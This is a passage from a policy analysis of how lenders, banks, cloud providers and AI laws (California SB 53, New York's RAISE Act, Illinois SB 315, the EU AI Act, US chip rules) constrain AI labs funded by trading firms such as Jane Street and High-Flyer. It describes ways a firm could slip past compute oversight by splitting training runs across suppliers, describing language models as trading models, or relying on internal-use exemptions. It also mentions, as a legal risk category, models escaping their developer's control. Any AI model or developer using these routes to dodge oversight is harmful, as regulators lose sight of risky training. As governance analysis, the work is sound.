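Lenders rely heavily on rating agencies to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P Global Ratings' *Hudson River Trading Upgraded To BB On Improved Capital Position* (2024) attributes the firm's upgrade to its strong earnings, its cash and its ability to pay interest. Outlook Business' *Jane Street plans to repay its $5.5 billion floating-rate loan early* reports that S&P worries about Jane Street's rapid growth and its market and operational risks.

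Another agency, Fitch, watches Jane Street's leverage, which is roughly the firm's assets divided by its owners' capital. Leverage was 6.2 in the first quarter of 2026, and Fitch may downgrade the firm if it reaches 10. If Jane Street lost a share x of its capital and sold nothing, it would reach that level when

(6.2 − x) ÷ (1 − x) = 10,

which gives x ≈ 0.42. The firm would have to lose about 42% of its capital. An AI lab that cost $1 billion a year would use up around 3% of the capital Jane Street had in early 2025, so Fitch would hardly notice it.

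No published term of either firm's debt restricts AI research. S&P Global's January 2021 summary of a $2.15 billion Jane Street loan lists even the financial covenants as "N/A", which probably means the loan had none. The agreement behind the 2026 notes is private, so it could contain a clause about AI, but that would be very unusual. The lenders know they may be paying for AI computing, because Fitch expected some of the money to go to technology infrastructure.

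Lenders can get information that the public can't. Jane Street had to tell prospective lenders about its $15 billion July loss, according to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses $15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Reporters then found out. But the same deal moved the firm's debt to a smaller group of lenders, and CFi.CN's *Jane Street拟将110亿债务转为私人信贷* (2026) reported that the firm would no longer have to give the wider market quarterly reports.

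The old debt wasn't very public either. The law firm Cahill (2025) describes Jane Street's 2025 notes as a Rule 144A offering. Companies sell such bonds only to large institutions and don't register them with the SEC, as Bisnow's *Wall Street Is Funding The AI Build-Out With Bonds* explains. Still, dozens of institutions reading quarterly accounts are more likely than a handful to notice something odd or to talk about it.

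The buyers of Jane Street's new notes include Pimco, Capital Group and Fidelity, Doherty and colleagues report. A few lenders of that size could bargain better than a crowd of bondholders because they could agree on a demand more easily. But lenders have the most influence just before they hand over the money. Jane Street already has the money, and the first notes don't fall due until August 2031. Unless the firm wants to borrow more or breaks its agreement, the lenders can do little before then except sell the notes.

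### Banks and clearing houses

The banks that serve a trading firm day to day, called prime brokers, have much more power over it. They lend the firm money and shares and hold collateral, called margin, in case it can't pay. The DESK's 2025 article put Jane Street's long-term debt at less than 30% of the margin it had posted with prime brokers, so that margin must have averaged more than $35 billion.

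If a firm's positions lose value, its broker can immediately demand more margin and sell the positions if the firm doesn't pay. For example, a fund with $1 billion of its own money and $3 billion borrowed from its broker can hold $4 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $400 million, or 40% of its own money, leaving $600 million to absorb further losses before the broker's loan exceeds the value of the shares.

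In July 2026, banks put pressure on Situational Awareness, the hedge fund behind much of Jane Street's loss that month. PPC Land reports that the fund's holdings were worth about four times its own capital. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America demanded more margin on 30 and 31 July, and the fund sold all its listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel. It lost about 67% that month, and at that leverage a 17% fall in the shares is enough to cause such a loss. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* also attributes the sale partly to pressure from the banks.

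No investor or customer has forced an AI lab to change course that quickly. But the banks acted because the shares had fallen, and they would have no similar reason to act if Jane Street's internal model learned to break into networks, unless the model also started placing bad trades or a large lawsuit followed.

A clearing house guarantees that both sides of a trade will pay, so it can ask for more collateral or expel a member. An exchange can disconnect a firm whose programs send faulty orders. Both may ask how a trading program works, but their business doesn't cover a language model that never trades.

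People who trade with Jane Street could refuse to deal with it, but on an exchange they usually don't know whom they are trading with. Investors who deal with the firm directly would have to give up good prices over a model they have probably never heard of.

### What a cloud company could check

A cloud company is the outside party most likely to notice the training itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies to help enforce AI rules, much as they use banks to fight money laundering. The cloud company would protect customers' models from theft and record how much computing its large customers use. It would also check who those customers are and what kind of work they do, and could restrict any that broke the rules.

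An earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), sets out how the identity checks might begin. The government would set a threshold of computing power that catches frontier developers and few others, and update it over time. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report those that posed a high risk. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the scheme, a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without needing to read the customer's code or data.

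Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the customer would reach it after about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million, which is less than 1% of what Jane Street has committed to cloud companies.

Jane Street could therefore cross the threshold with market models alone, and the cloud company might not be able to tell them from language models. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic technical data would probably show whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing power it has used. But they say a cloud company can't currently verify the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data. That is a serious gap here, because the training data distinguishes a model of share prices from a model of language. If the cloud company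 asked, Jane Street could truthfully reply that it trains large models for trading.

A firm could also avoid the check by splitting the work. If Jane Street used 30 million chip-hours at CoreWeave, 25 million at Crusoe and 15 million in its own building, its usage at neither supplier would trigger a warning set at half the threshold. A supplier's records don't cover a customer's own chips or its use of other suppliers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists both weaknesses.

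In 2024 Heim and colleagues could argue that training a large model required all the chips to be in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says newer methods have made it more feasible to spread a large run across scattered hardware. A firm could also pre-train at one site and do post-training at another without any new method. A regulator could partly solve this by adding up the usage records itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies log all use under verified identities, let regulators inspect the logs, and deny unverified customers access above the threshold.

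*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that some critics think such checks conflict with privacy law. Heim and colleagues answer that privacy law mainly protects individuals, whereas these customers are a small number of companies. Trading firms would probably still object, because records of when they retrain their models could help a rival.

The United States began to set up a narrower version. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Those checks would not have covered Jane Street, which is American. The order also required American companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or had a very large computing cluster. This requirement could have applied to Jane Street. Heim and colleagues wanted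 cloud companies to keep records on large domestic customers too, which would have helped the government check companies' reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### When the customer also owns part of the supplier

Jane Street is both a customer and a shareholder of CoreWeave. In August 2025 it disclosed nearly 20 million shares, or 5.4% of the company, on a form for investors who don't intend to influence control (*CoreWeave stock rises after Jane Street discloses 5.4% stake* (2025)). More than half of that position was in the firm's options division (Kawa, *CoreWeave rallies as Jane Street reveals 5.4% stake*). A market maker often holds shares to balance options it has sold, so a large stake doesn't necessarily mean it wants a say in the company.

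The April 2026 purchase was a more deliberate investment. Jane Street bought 9,174,311 new CoreWeave shares at $109 each alongside its $6 billion cloud contract. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) mentions no board seat or veto. The only special right it mentions lets Jane Street include its shares if CoreWeave registers others for sale.

Then on 7 December 2026 CoreWeave announced that Jane Street was investing another $3 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* that Jane Street pays $60 each for 7 million shares and 43 million pre-funded warrants, and gets the right to buy 50 million more shares at $95. A pre-funded warrant is a share that the buyer has almost entirely paid for but not yet taken, and it normally carries no vote until the buyer takes it. CoreWeave's shares had closed at about $48, so Jane Street paid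 roughly $600 million over the market price, though the right to buy at $95 may be worth much of that.

Jane Street still has few votes at CoreWeave, but CoreWeave needs its money. McMurray's *The impending boom of compute trading markets* reports that in October, trading in insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a 60% chance of default within five years. Jane Street's new $3 billion investment is nearly a third of the roughly $9.5 billion in fresh funding tallied in Hedgeweek's *Jane Street invests further $3bn in AI cloud provider CoreWeave*. But Jane Street is a minor customer, as its $6 billion contract is under 5% of the $132.5 billion of orders that CoreWeave reported in November.

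If a manager at CoreWeave noticed something worrying in Jane Street's computing, reporting it would mean reporting one of the company's main sources of rescue money, and might also put a loan at risk. CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion in August against customer contracts, reportedly for capacity that Anthropic, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading will use, and the customers must pay whether or not they use the chips (The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026)). If CoreWeave cut one of them off, it could lose some of the income meant to repay the loan. CoreWeave said the agreement lets it rent the chips to someone else once the first contracts end, but that doesn't help much if it cuts off a customer mid-contract.

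There is no evidence that CoreWeave has faced such a choice. Jane Street's stake could even help a little, because Jane Street would share the cost if CoreWeave were fined for ignoring a reporting law. The conflict is also not unique to trading firms. Microsoft supplied OpenAI and invested in it, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. In all these cases, a legal duty to report automatically would work better than asking the supplier to use its judgement.

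### When the firm runs its own data centre

Jane Street can avoid the cloud company's checks by using its own data centres. Heim and colleagues anticipated this and wrote that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. Under their proposal, Jane Street would count as its own provider of computing power and have to keep the same records. But the paper's starting point is that governments can't always trust what AI companies report about themselves, so the scheme needs government inspectors or some other outside check for a firm's own data centre.

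A landlord puts little pressure on a lab over what it trains. In August a data centre project in Oklahoma called Zenith Arc issued $2.25 billion of bonds backed by a Jane Street lease, according to Cobo's *Jane Street Lease Backs $2.25 Billion Green Data Center Bond Issuance* (2026). Campbell reported in *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* that the debt had soured by September. Buyers of data centre bonds protect themselves with financial terms that apply whatever the tenant is training. Often the tenant pays rent into an account controlled by an independent trustee so that bondholders get paid first, as White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* describes.

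### Chip makers, insurers and the state

Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has sold to a big customer and could refuse to sell it the next generation, but it has no obvious reason to refuse a customer that pays and obeys export law. Chips the customer already has would keep working even if Nvidia refused. Heim and Egan make a related point in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, that export controls can determine where a chip first goes but give no direct control over where it goes afterwards.

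An insurer would ask about an internal model only if the policy covered damage the model might cause, and some insurers now exclude AI. A firm that sells nothing also has no customers requiring it to carry insurance.

Unlike lenders and suppliers, the state can demand documents from anyone. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reports that less than four weeks after Situational Awareness sold its shares, the SEC had sent subpoenas about the fund to major Wall Street banks. The SEC was responding to a threat to markets. A securities regulator has no comparable reason to ask what an internal model can do to somebody's network, so that scrutiny depends on laws written for AI. In China, the state also has a small vote in DeepSeek through a state investment fund.

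### Three kinds of lab

The outside pressures on a lab depend on what it does with its models. The table assumes that a trading parent pays for the lab in each case.

| Outside party | Lab that serves only its parent's trading | Lab that gives away open weights | Lab that sells access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | None outside the firm | Can test the model, but have no payments to withhold | Can stop paying |
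| Lenders to the parent | See the cost, probably not the model | Can see the model, but mainly watch the cost | Watch the cost, the revenue and any lawsuits |
| Prime brokers and clearing houses | React to trading losses | React to trading losses | React to trading losses |
| Cloud company, if the lab rents its chips | Could notice a large training run and cut it off | Could do the same, but can't stop copies running elsewhere | Could stop both the training and the sales |
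| Insurers | Little reason to ask | Little reason to ask, unless the lab wants cover | May matter if customers insist on cover |
| The state | May not know the model exists | Can test it, but can't recall it | Can test it and order the lab to stop selling it |

XTX Markets' XTY Labs is an example of the first kind, and IQuestLab is an example of the second. DeepSeek gives away its weights and also sells access to its models.

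People who have downloaded a model can put little pressure on its maker because they already have everything they need. The model is a file on their own computers, and it keeps working if they fall out with the lab or the lab closes. If two hundred companies that each pay a lab $100,000 a year leave over a safety problem, the lab loses $20 million a year. If they had been using a free download, the lab would lose nothing and might not know they had gone. Some may pay another company to run the model for them, but then that company loses the money when they leave.

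Users of open weights can put pressure on a lab by publishing the faults they find in a model and choosing a different one next time. That would hurt a lab that cares about its reputation among developers, as Liang says DeepSeek does. But a lab with a rich parent can ignore bad publicity for longer than one that depends on sales.

Paying customers may not have much influence either. If Liang was right that DeepSeek could double its price without losing many customers, there is little reason to think many would leave over safety.

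### Credit and market risk

A lab inside a trading firm is still exposed to some financial pressure. Jane Street owes $14.6 billion on its notes alone and has tens of billions of dollars with banks that can demand more at short notice. A self-funded start-up with cash and no debt would face much less of it.

These firms do face outside pressure, but the evidence suggests it concerns whether they can pay their debts and cover their trades. The published ratings address capital, leverage and trading losses, and the banks that moved against Situational Awareness were protecting their loans.

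A dangerous model may be only a small credit risk to lenders, even though a court could make the firm pay for an accident. They lose money only after the owners' capital is gone, and Jane Street has a great deal of it. Investors bought its notes in August after hearing about a $15 billion loss, though it had earned far more than that in the same year. An AI accident that cost the firm $5 billion might not worry them much, even if it did $50 billion of damage to other people.

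Pressure from lenders is more likely to limit how much a trading firm spends on AI than how carefully it works. Lenders would have good reason to object if Jane Street borrowed tens of billions to compete with OpenAI, and their objections may help keep trading firms away from the frontier. The same pressure could also weaken safety work, because a firm might have to cut its lab's budget quickly after a bad month of trading, and safety testing is easier to cut than the research the firm hopes will make money.

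## Laws that apply whoever pays for the research

A government can fine a trading firm or demand its documents no matter how the firm funds its research, whereas lenders and banks can pressure it only by threatening to withhold something it needs. Whether the newer AI laws apply to a firm depends mostly on how much compute the firm used for its model, what kind of model it is, and who can use it.

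Suppose a trading firm had $10 billion in revenue last year and has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what xAI used for Grok 3. The firm never releases the model. Its head office is in New York, and staff in Chicago, San Francisco and Amsterdam also use the model, mainly to write trading software and read company reports. No trading firm is known to have done this, but Jane Street could afford to.

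### The tests in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, with nearly the same definitions. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first and has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. The computing power used for the firm's model is three times the threshold.

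A foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A model that writes software and summarises reports meets all three conditions.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer. The firm's revenue is 20 times the $500 million threshold, and it counts even though all of it came from trading.

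### What the firm would owe for a model it never releases

Under SB 53, the firm must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the firm's oversight. It must explain how the firm reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. About every three months, the firm must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of risks from internal use.

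A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage, so if the firm's model caused a stock market crash that wiped out $100 billion of share value but did no other harm, the crash would not be a catastrophe under this law.

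The firm would not have to publish a transparency report on the model, because developers must publish one only when they "deploy" a model, which means making it available to a third party. The public would learn from the framework that the firm trains frontier models, but not what this one can do. The regular summaries go to officials in confidence, and the firm may remove trade secrets from anything it publishes if it explains why.

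The firm also writes its own framework, so it can keep its duties vague by writing a vague one. New York's version is slightly stricter on this point because the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", so it covers a model that a trading firm runs only on its own computers there. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act, but only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the act's main safety duties.

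Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the firm can insist that the auditor read them on the firm's premises and take no copies, which should reassure a company worried about its trading secrets. The audit covers the firm's compliance with the law and the quality of its internal controls, but doesn't test the model itself.

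| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Risk summaries on internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Must register and name large owners | No | Yes | Yes |
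| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

To register in New York or Illinois, a privately owned trading firm would have to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and officials would publish its name in a list of large frontier developers. But these laws depend on the firm registering itself. If it didn't register in New York, the state could charge it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees it should have paid. A $1 million penalty is 0.01% of its annual revenue. A firm that wanted to keep its model secret would probably worry more about publicity than fines if someone reported it.

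### Who could report it

The SEC's whistleblower rule would be little help to the researcher who finds that the firm's model can break into other companies' networks. California's law can protect that researcher even if the firm has broken no rule.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the firm's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". An agreement like the one D. E. Shaw once used would be unlawful if it prevented such a report. If the firm punished the employee and the case went to court, the employee would first have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The firm would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would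 have done the same without the report.

However, the definition of a covered employee includes only people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who comes across the problem while fixing a trading program probably doesn't. California's general whistleblower law still protects staff who report violations. A trading firm might have very few people with safety duties, and none if it never set up a safety team. The section also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist.

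Illinois protects the same narrow group but lacks California's rules on the burden of proof and lawyers' fees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act. The omission is notable because Jane Street and Hudson River Trading have their headquarters in the state. A researcher there would still have some protection, because New York's general labour law covers employees who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

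### Changing one fact at a time

None of the three state laws applies to a model trained only on market data, however much compute the firm uses. A model must meet every part of the definition to be covered. Billions of prices might count as a "broad" data set, but a model that only forecasts prices has neither general output nor a wide range of tasks. This result is sensible as long as the model really is limited to markets, but officials have no regular way to check, because a firm with only market models files nothing.

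A firm could also download another developer's language model, such as DeepSeek's V3, and train it further on financial news. Under California law, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a firm that made modest changes to a downloaded model would probably not qualify.

The firm's model, at 10²⁵ FLOP, is also outside the state laws, which have a threshold of 10²⁶. High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer 2 cluster could have done 10²⁵ FLOP in about three months. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too. The state's technology department must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. The threshold will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. The law firm Crowell &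 Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, up from a handful today.

Now suppose the original model belongs to a separate company that has no revenue. If the trading firm controls that company, its $10 billion counts and nothing changes. The same is true if one person controls both, as Liang controls DeepSeek and High-Flyer. DeepSeek's own revenue in May 2026, at $400 million to $500 million a year, was at or just below the $500 million line. With High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025 added, the pair would be far above it. After a losing year, when those fees might be about $60 million, they would be close to the line again. (Whether DeepSeek has trained anything above 10²⁶ FLOP is a separate question; V3 used about a thirtieth of that.)

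The result is different if the trading firm funds the lab without controlling it, for example by giving it $2 billion in return for a third of the profits but no votes. The lab is then a frontier developer but not a large one, unless someone else with large revenue controls it. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and in California and Illinois it could not silence its safety staff. But it would not need a framework, summaries or an audit. The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not fine the lab under them, even for hiding an incident.

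### Whether Europe's law covers internal use

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The firm's model used 30 times that much compute. A developer must notify the European Commission when its model reaches the threshold, and may have to do so before training ends if it can foresee reaching it, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). It must then assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The maximum for this firm would be $300 million.

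These duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and it isn't clear that a firm does so by letting its Amsterdam staff use one. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) explains that "making available on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. A lab that gives away weights, as IQuestLab does, can therefore be covered without earning anything. A firm that supplies its model to nobody else has a better argument that the law doesn't cover it.

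The most relevant passage is recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the act's binding articles. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, it exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are "not essential for providing a product or a ..." and people's rights are not affected. The next sentence seems to remove the exemption for the most powerful models, stating that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations" in the act.

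On a plain reading, the firm's model is covered, because it was trained with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But a recital helps courts interpret the articles and can't create a duty by itself. A company that never places a model on the market could also argue that none of the obligations are "relevant" to it.

The EU AI Act could also apply to the firm's model through a system built on it. According to Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a model used inside a company is normally part of a larger system with an interface and access to tools. The act covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, and recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. On this reading, if the firm built a coding assistant on its model and gave it to the Amsterdam staff, the act's duties for general-purpose models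 would apply. Apollo Research finds this more persuasive than the opposing view, which is that the act's article on scope mentions "putting into service" only for systems, not for general-purpose models. It still considers the question open, as does Pistillo (2025) in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a longer legal commentary on the same arguments.

The firm probably could not rely on the research exemptions. One covers models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research reads this exemption narrowly, as not covering research aimed at a product, and a model that writes trading software has an obvious commercial use. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It would protect the firm during training but not once its staff began using the model for their work.

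The internal-use exemption also applies differently to proprietary trading firms and quantitative funds. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties, and the Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the point. A fund that used the model to choose investments for European clients would be providing them with a service, but a firm that trades only its owners' money has no clients. A market maker is a less clear case because other traders rely on its prices, though it could argue that quoting them is ordinary trading and not a service.

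A model trained only on market data falls outside the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". As a working test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model built from downloaded weights can also count, and the firm becomes responsible for it as a provider if the additional training uses more than a third of the original compute, which for DeepSeek-V3 would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

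If the firm's model is trained with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP in total, it is not presumed to have systemic risk, because the presumption applies only above that amount. The Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk, but otherwise the exemption for purely internal processes would probably apply. Turning the lab into a company without revenue would not change this, because the EU's thresholds don't depend on revenue.

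### China's rules and the hypothetical firm

If the firm were a quantitative fund in Shanghai, China's main rules on generative AI would not cover its model. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The Measures therefore cover DeepSeek's chatbot but would not cover a model that High-Flyer kept for its own staff. The commerce ministry's October 2026 proposal would not change this, since it concerns sharing frontier models abroad.

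China's government has other ways to find out what a company is doing and to stop it, but these rules give the fund no routine duty to assess the model or report on it.

| The firm's model | Three US states | EU AI Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, internal use | Covered | Probably covered, but disputed | Not covered |
| Trained only on market data | Not covered | Not covered as a general-purpose model | Not covered |
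| 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered |
| Owned by a separate company with no revenue | Fully covered only if it has a large affiliate | Same as the first case | Not covered |

### The chip rule of November 2026

American export controls apply earlier than these laws, when a company obtains computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting chips in other countries, according to its announcement (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

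The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant compute" to certain customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Singapore company owned by a Chinese trading firm would count. The test resembles the affiliate test in the state laws, but it depends on the parent's location instead of its revenue.

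The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is reached at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s can do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than V3 needed. They would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked together, even if the owner only later switches existing chips to such a customer. A data centre that was already serving these customers above the limit has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

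The chip rule applies equally to language models and market models. It affects a Chinese quantitative fund that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to forecast share prices just as it would affect DeepSeek. This makes it the broadest of the laws considered here, but it also has the least to do with safety, because a licence depends on the customer's nationality and not on how carefully the customer works.

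The rule would barely affect an American firm. Importing chips into five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, now requires a licence, but qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, although the exporter must report the sale. The rule also formally removed a control on exporting model weights, which was part of a January 2025 regulation that the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Under that control, the firm might have needed a licence to send its unpublished model to an office in Hong Kong.

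### Regulating companies by what they spend

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company instead of the model in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. The rules would apply to companies that meet a trigger such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is a poor guide to a model's abilities, especially now that developers can improve a model greatly after pre-training. They also argue that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its weights and what it does with models before release.

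This approach would help with secretive firms in one respect, because a regulator could ask questions without first knowing that a particular model existed. A lab also couldn't avoid the rules by splitting its work into several models, each just below a compute threshold.

A spending test could still miss the hypothetical firm. At $2 per chip-hour, its training run would cost about $430 million, so the firm could spend another $500 million on experiments in the same year without reaching the $1 billion limit. The test might also have missed DeepSeek when it released R1. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, but over its whole history rather than in a single year. A lower limit would cover such labs, but also many companies that never approach the frontier.

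The same test would also cover trading firms that build only market models. Jane Street has committed about $19 billion to cloud computing, and much of its research on price forecasts is AI research by any ordinary definition. Lawmakers could count only spending on general-purpose models, but then they would need a way to divide the cost of a shared cluster. A firm that used the same cluster for trading research and for training a language model would have an incentive to record most of the cost as trading. An auditor with access to the cluster's scheduling records could check this, at some expense.

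California's law, passed a few months after the Carnegie paper, combines the two approaches by using compute to identify the models and revenue to identify the companies with the heaviest duties. Adding AI spending as an alternative to revenue would extend those duties to a rich lab that sells nothing. It would not cover market models, because the developer would still need to have trained a frontier model.

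### Voluntary commitments

No trading firm was among the first signatories of the main voluntary agreements. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks and set limits on the risks they would accept. The companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 were also technology companies, as were the best-known early signatories of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models.

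This probably reflects whom the organisers invited. Few people in 2024 thought of trading firms as developers of general-purpose AI, and most of the firms weren't. DeepSeek is the main exception among incubated labs. In December 2024, while High-Flyer was still paying for its research, it joined 16 other Chinese companies in signing safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. However, a promise in DeepSeek's own name wouldn't bind High-Flyer if High-Flyer trained a separate model.

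### The same model at a lab with investors

An investor-funded start-up that trained the same 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP model and kept it in-house would also owe no transparency report in the United States and fall outside China's rules, and European lawyers would have the same argument about recital 97. These gaps come from internal use, so they also matter for AI labs, which often use their models themselves before selling them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

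The exclusion of market models doesn't depend on funding either, since it would apply equally to a start-up that sold price forecasts. Three differences do come from the money or the business behind the lab:

- A proprietary trading firm serves no clients, which gives it a better claim to Europe's exemption for purely internal processes.
- A firm that sells no shares to the public escapes the risk disclosures that Anthropic had to make before its listing.
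- A founder can pay for a lab out of past trading profits. If the founder has closed or sold the trading firm, the lab may have billions of dollars to spend and no revenue that counts towards the $500 million test.

The revenue test also misses some investor-funded labs. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Its investors' revenue would count only if they controlled the company, and most investors in a start-up don't. If such a lab trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it would avoid most of the state laws' duties, while a lab controlled by a trading firm with $10 billion in revenue would have to meet them from the start.

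## DeepSeek's safety record beside that of investor-funded labs

If freedom from investors makes a lab careless, DeepSeek should have a worse safety record than similar labs that have investors. While High-Flyer funded it, DeepSeek did somewhat worse on most published measures than Zhipu, a Chinese lab with investors, but not clearly worse than Moonshot, which also had investors. DeepSeek's record has improved since outsiders bought shares in June 2026, though the improvement has several other likely causes.

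### Choosing labs to compare

Other Chinese labs are a better comparison for DeepSeek than the leading American labs. The Chinese labs share DeepSeek's government and its trouble buying advanced chips, and most of them publish weights too, so it is easier to see whether funding matters. The leading American labs have far more chips and staff than DeepSeek, work under different laws, and mostly keep the weights of their best models private. If DeepSeek's models are easier to misuse than Anthropic's, any of these differences could be the cause.

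| Lab | Main source of money in early 2026 | Weights of its best models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer and its founder | Published |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Investors; listed in January 2026 | Published |
| Moonshot | Investors | Published |
| MiniMax | Investors; listed in January 2026 | Mostly published |
| Alibaba | Profits of a large listed company | Private, though it publishes other models |

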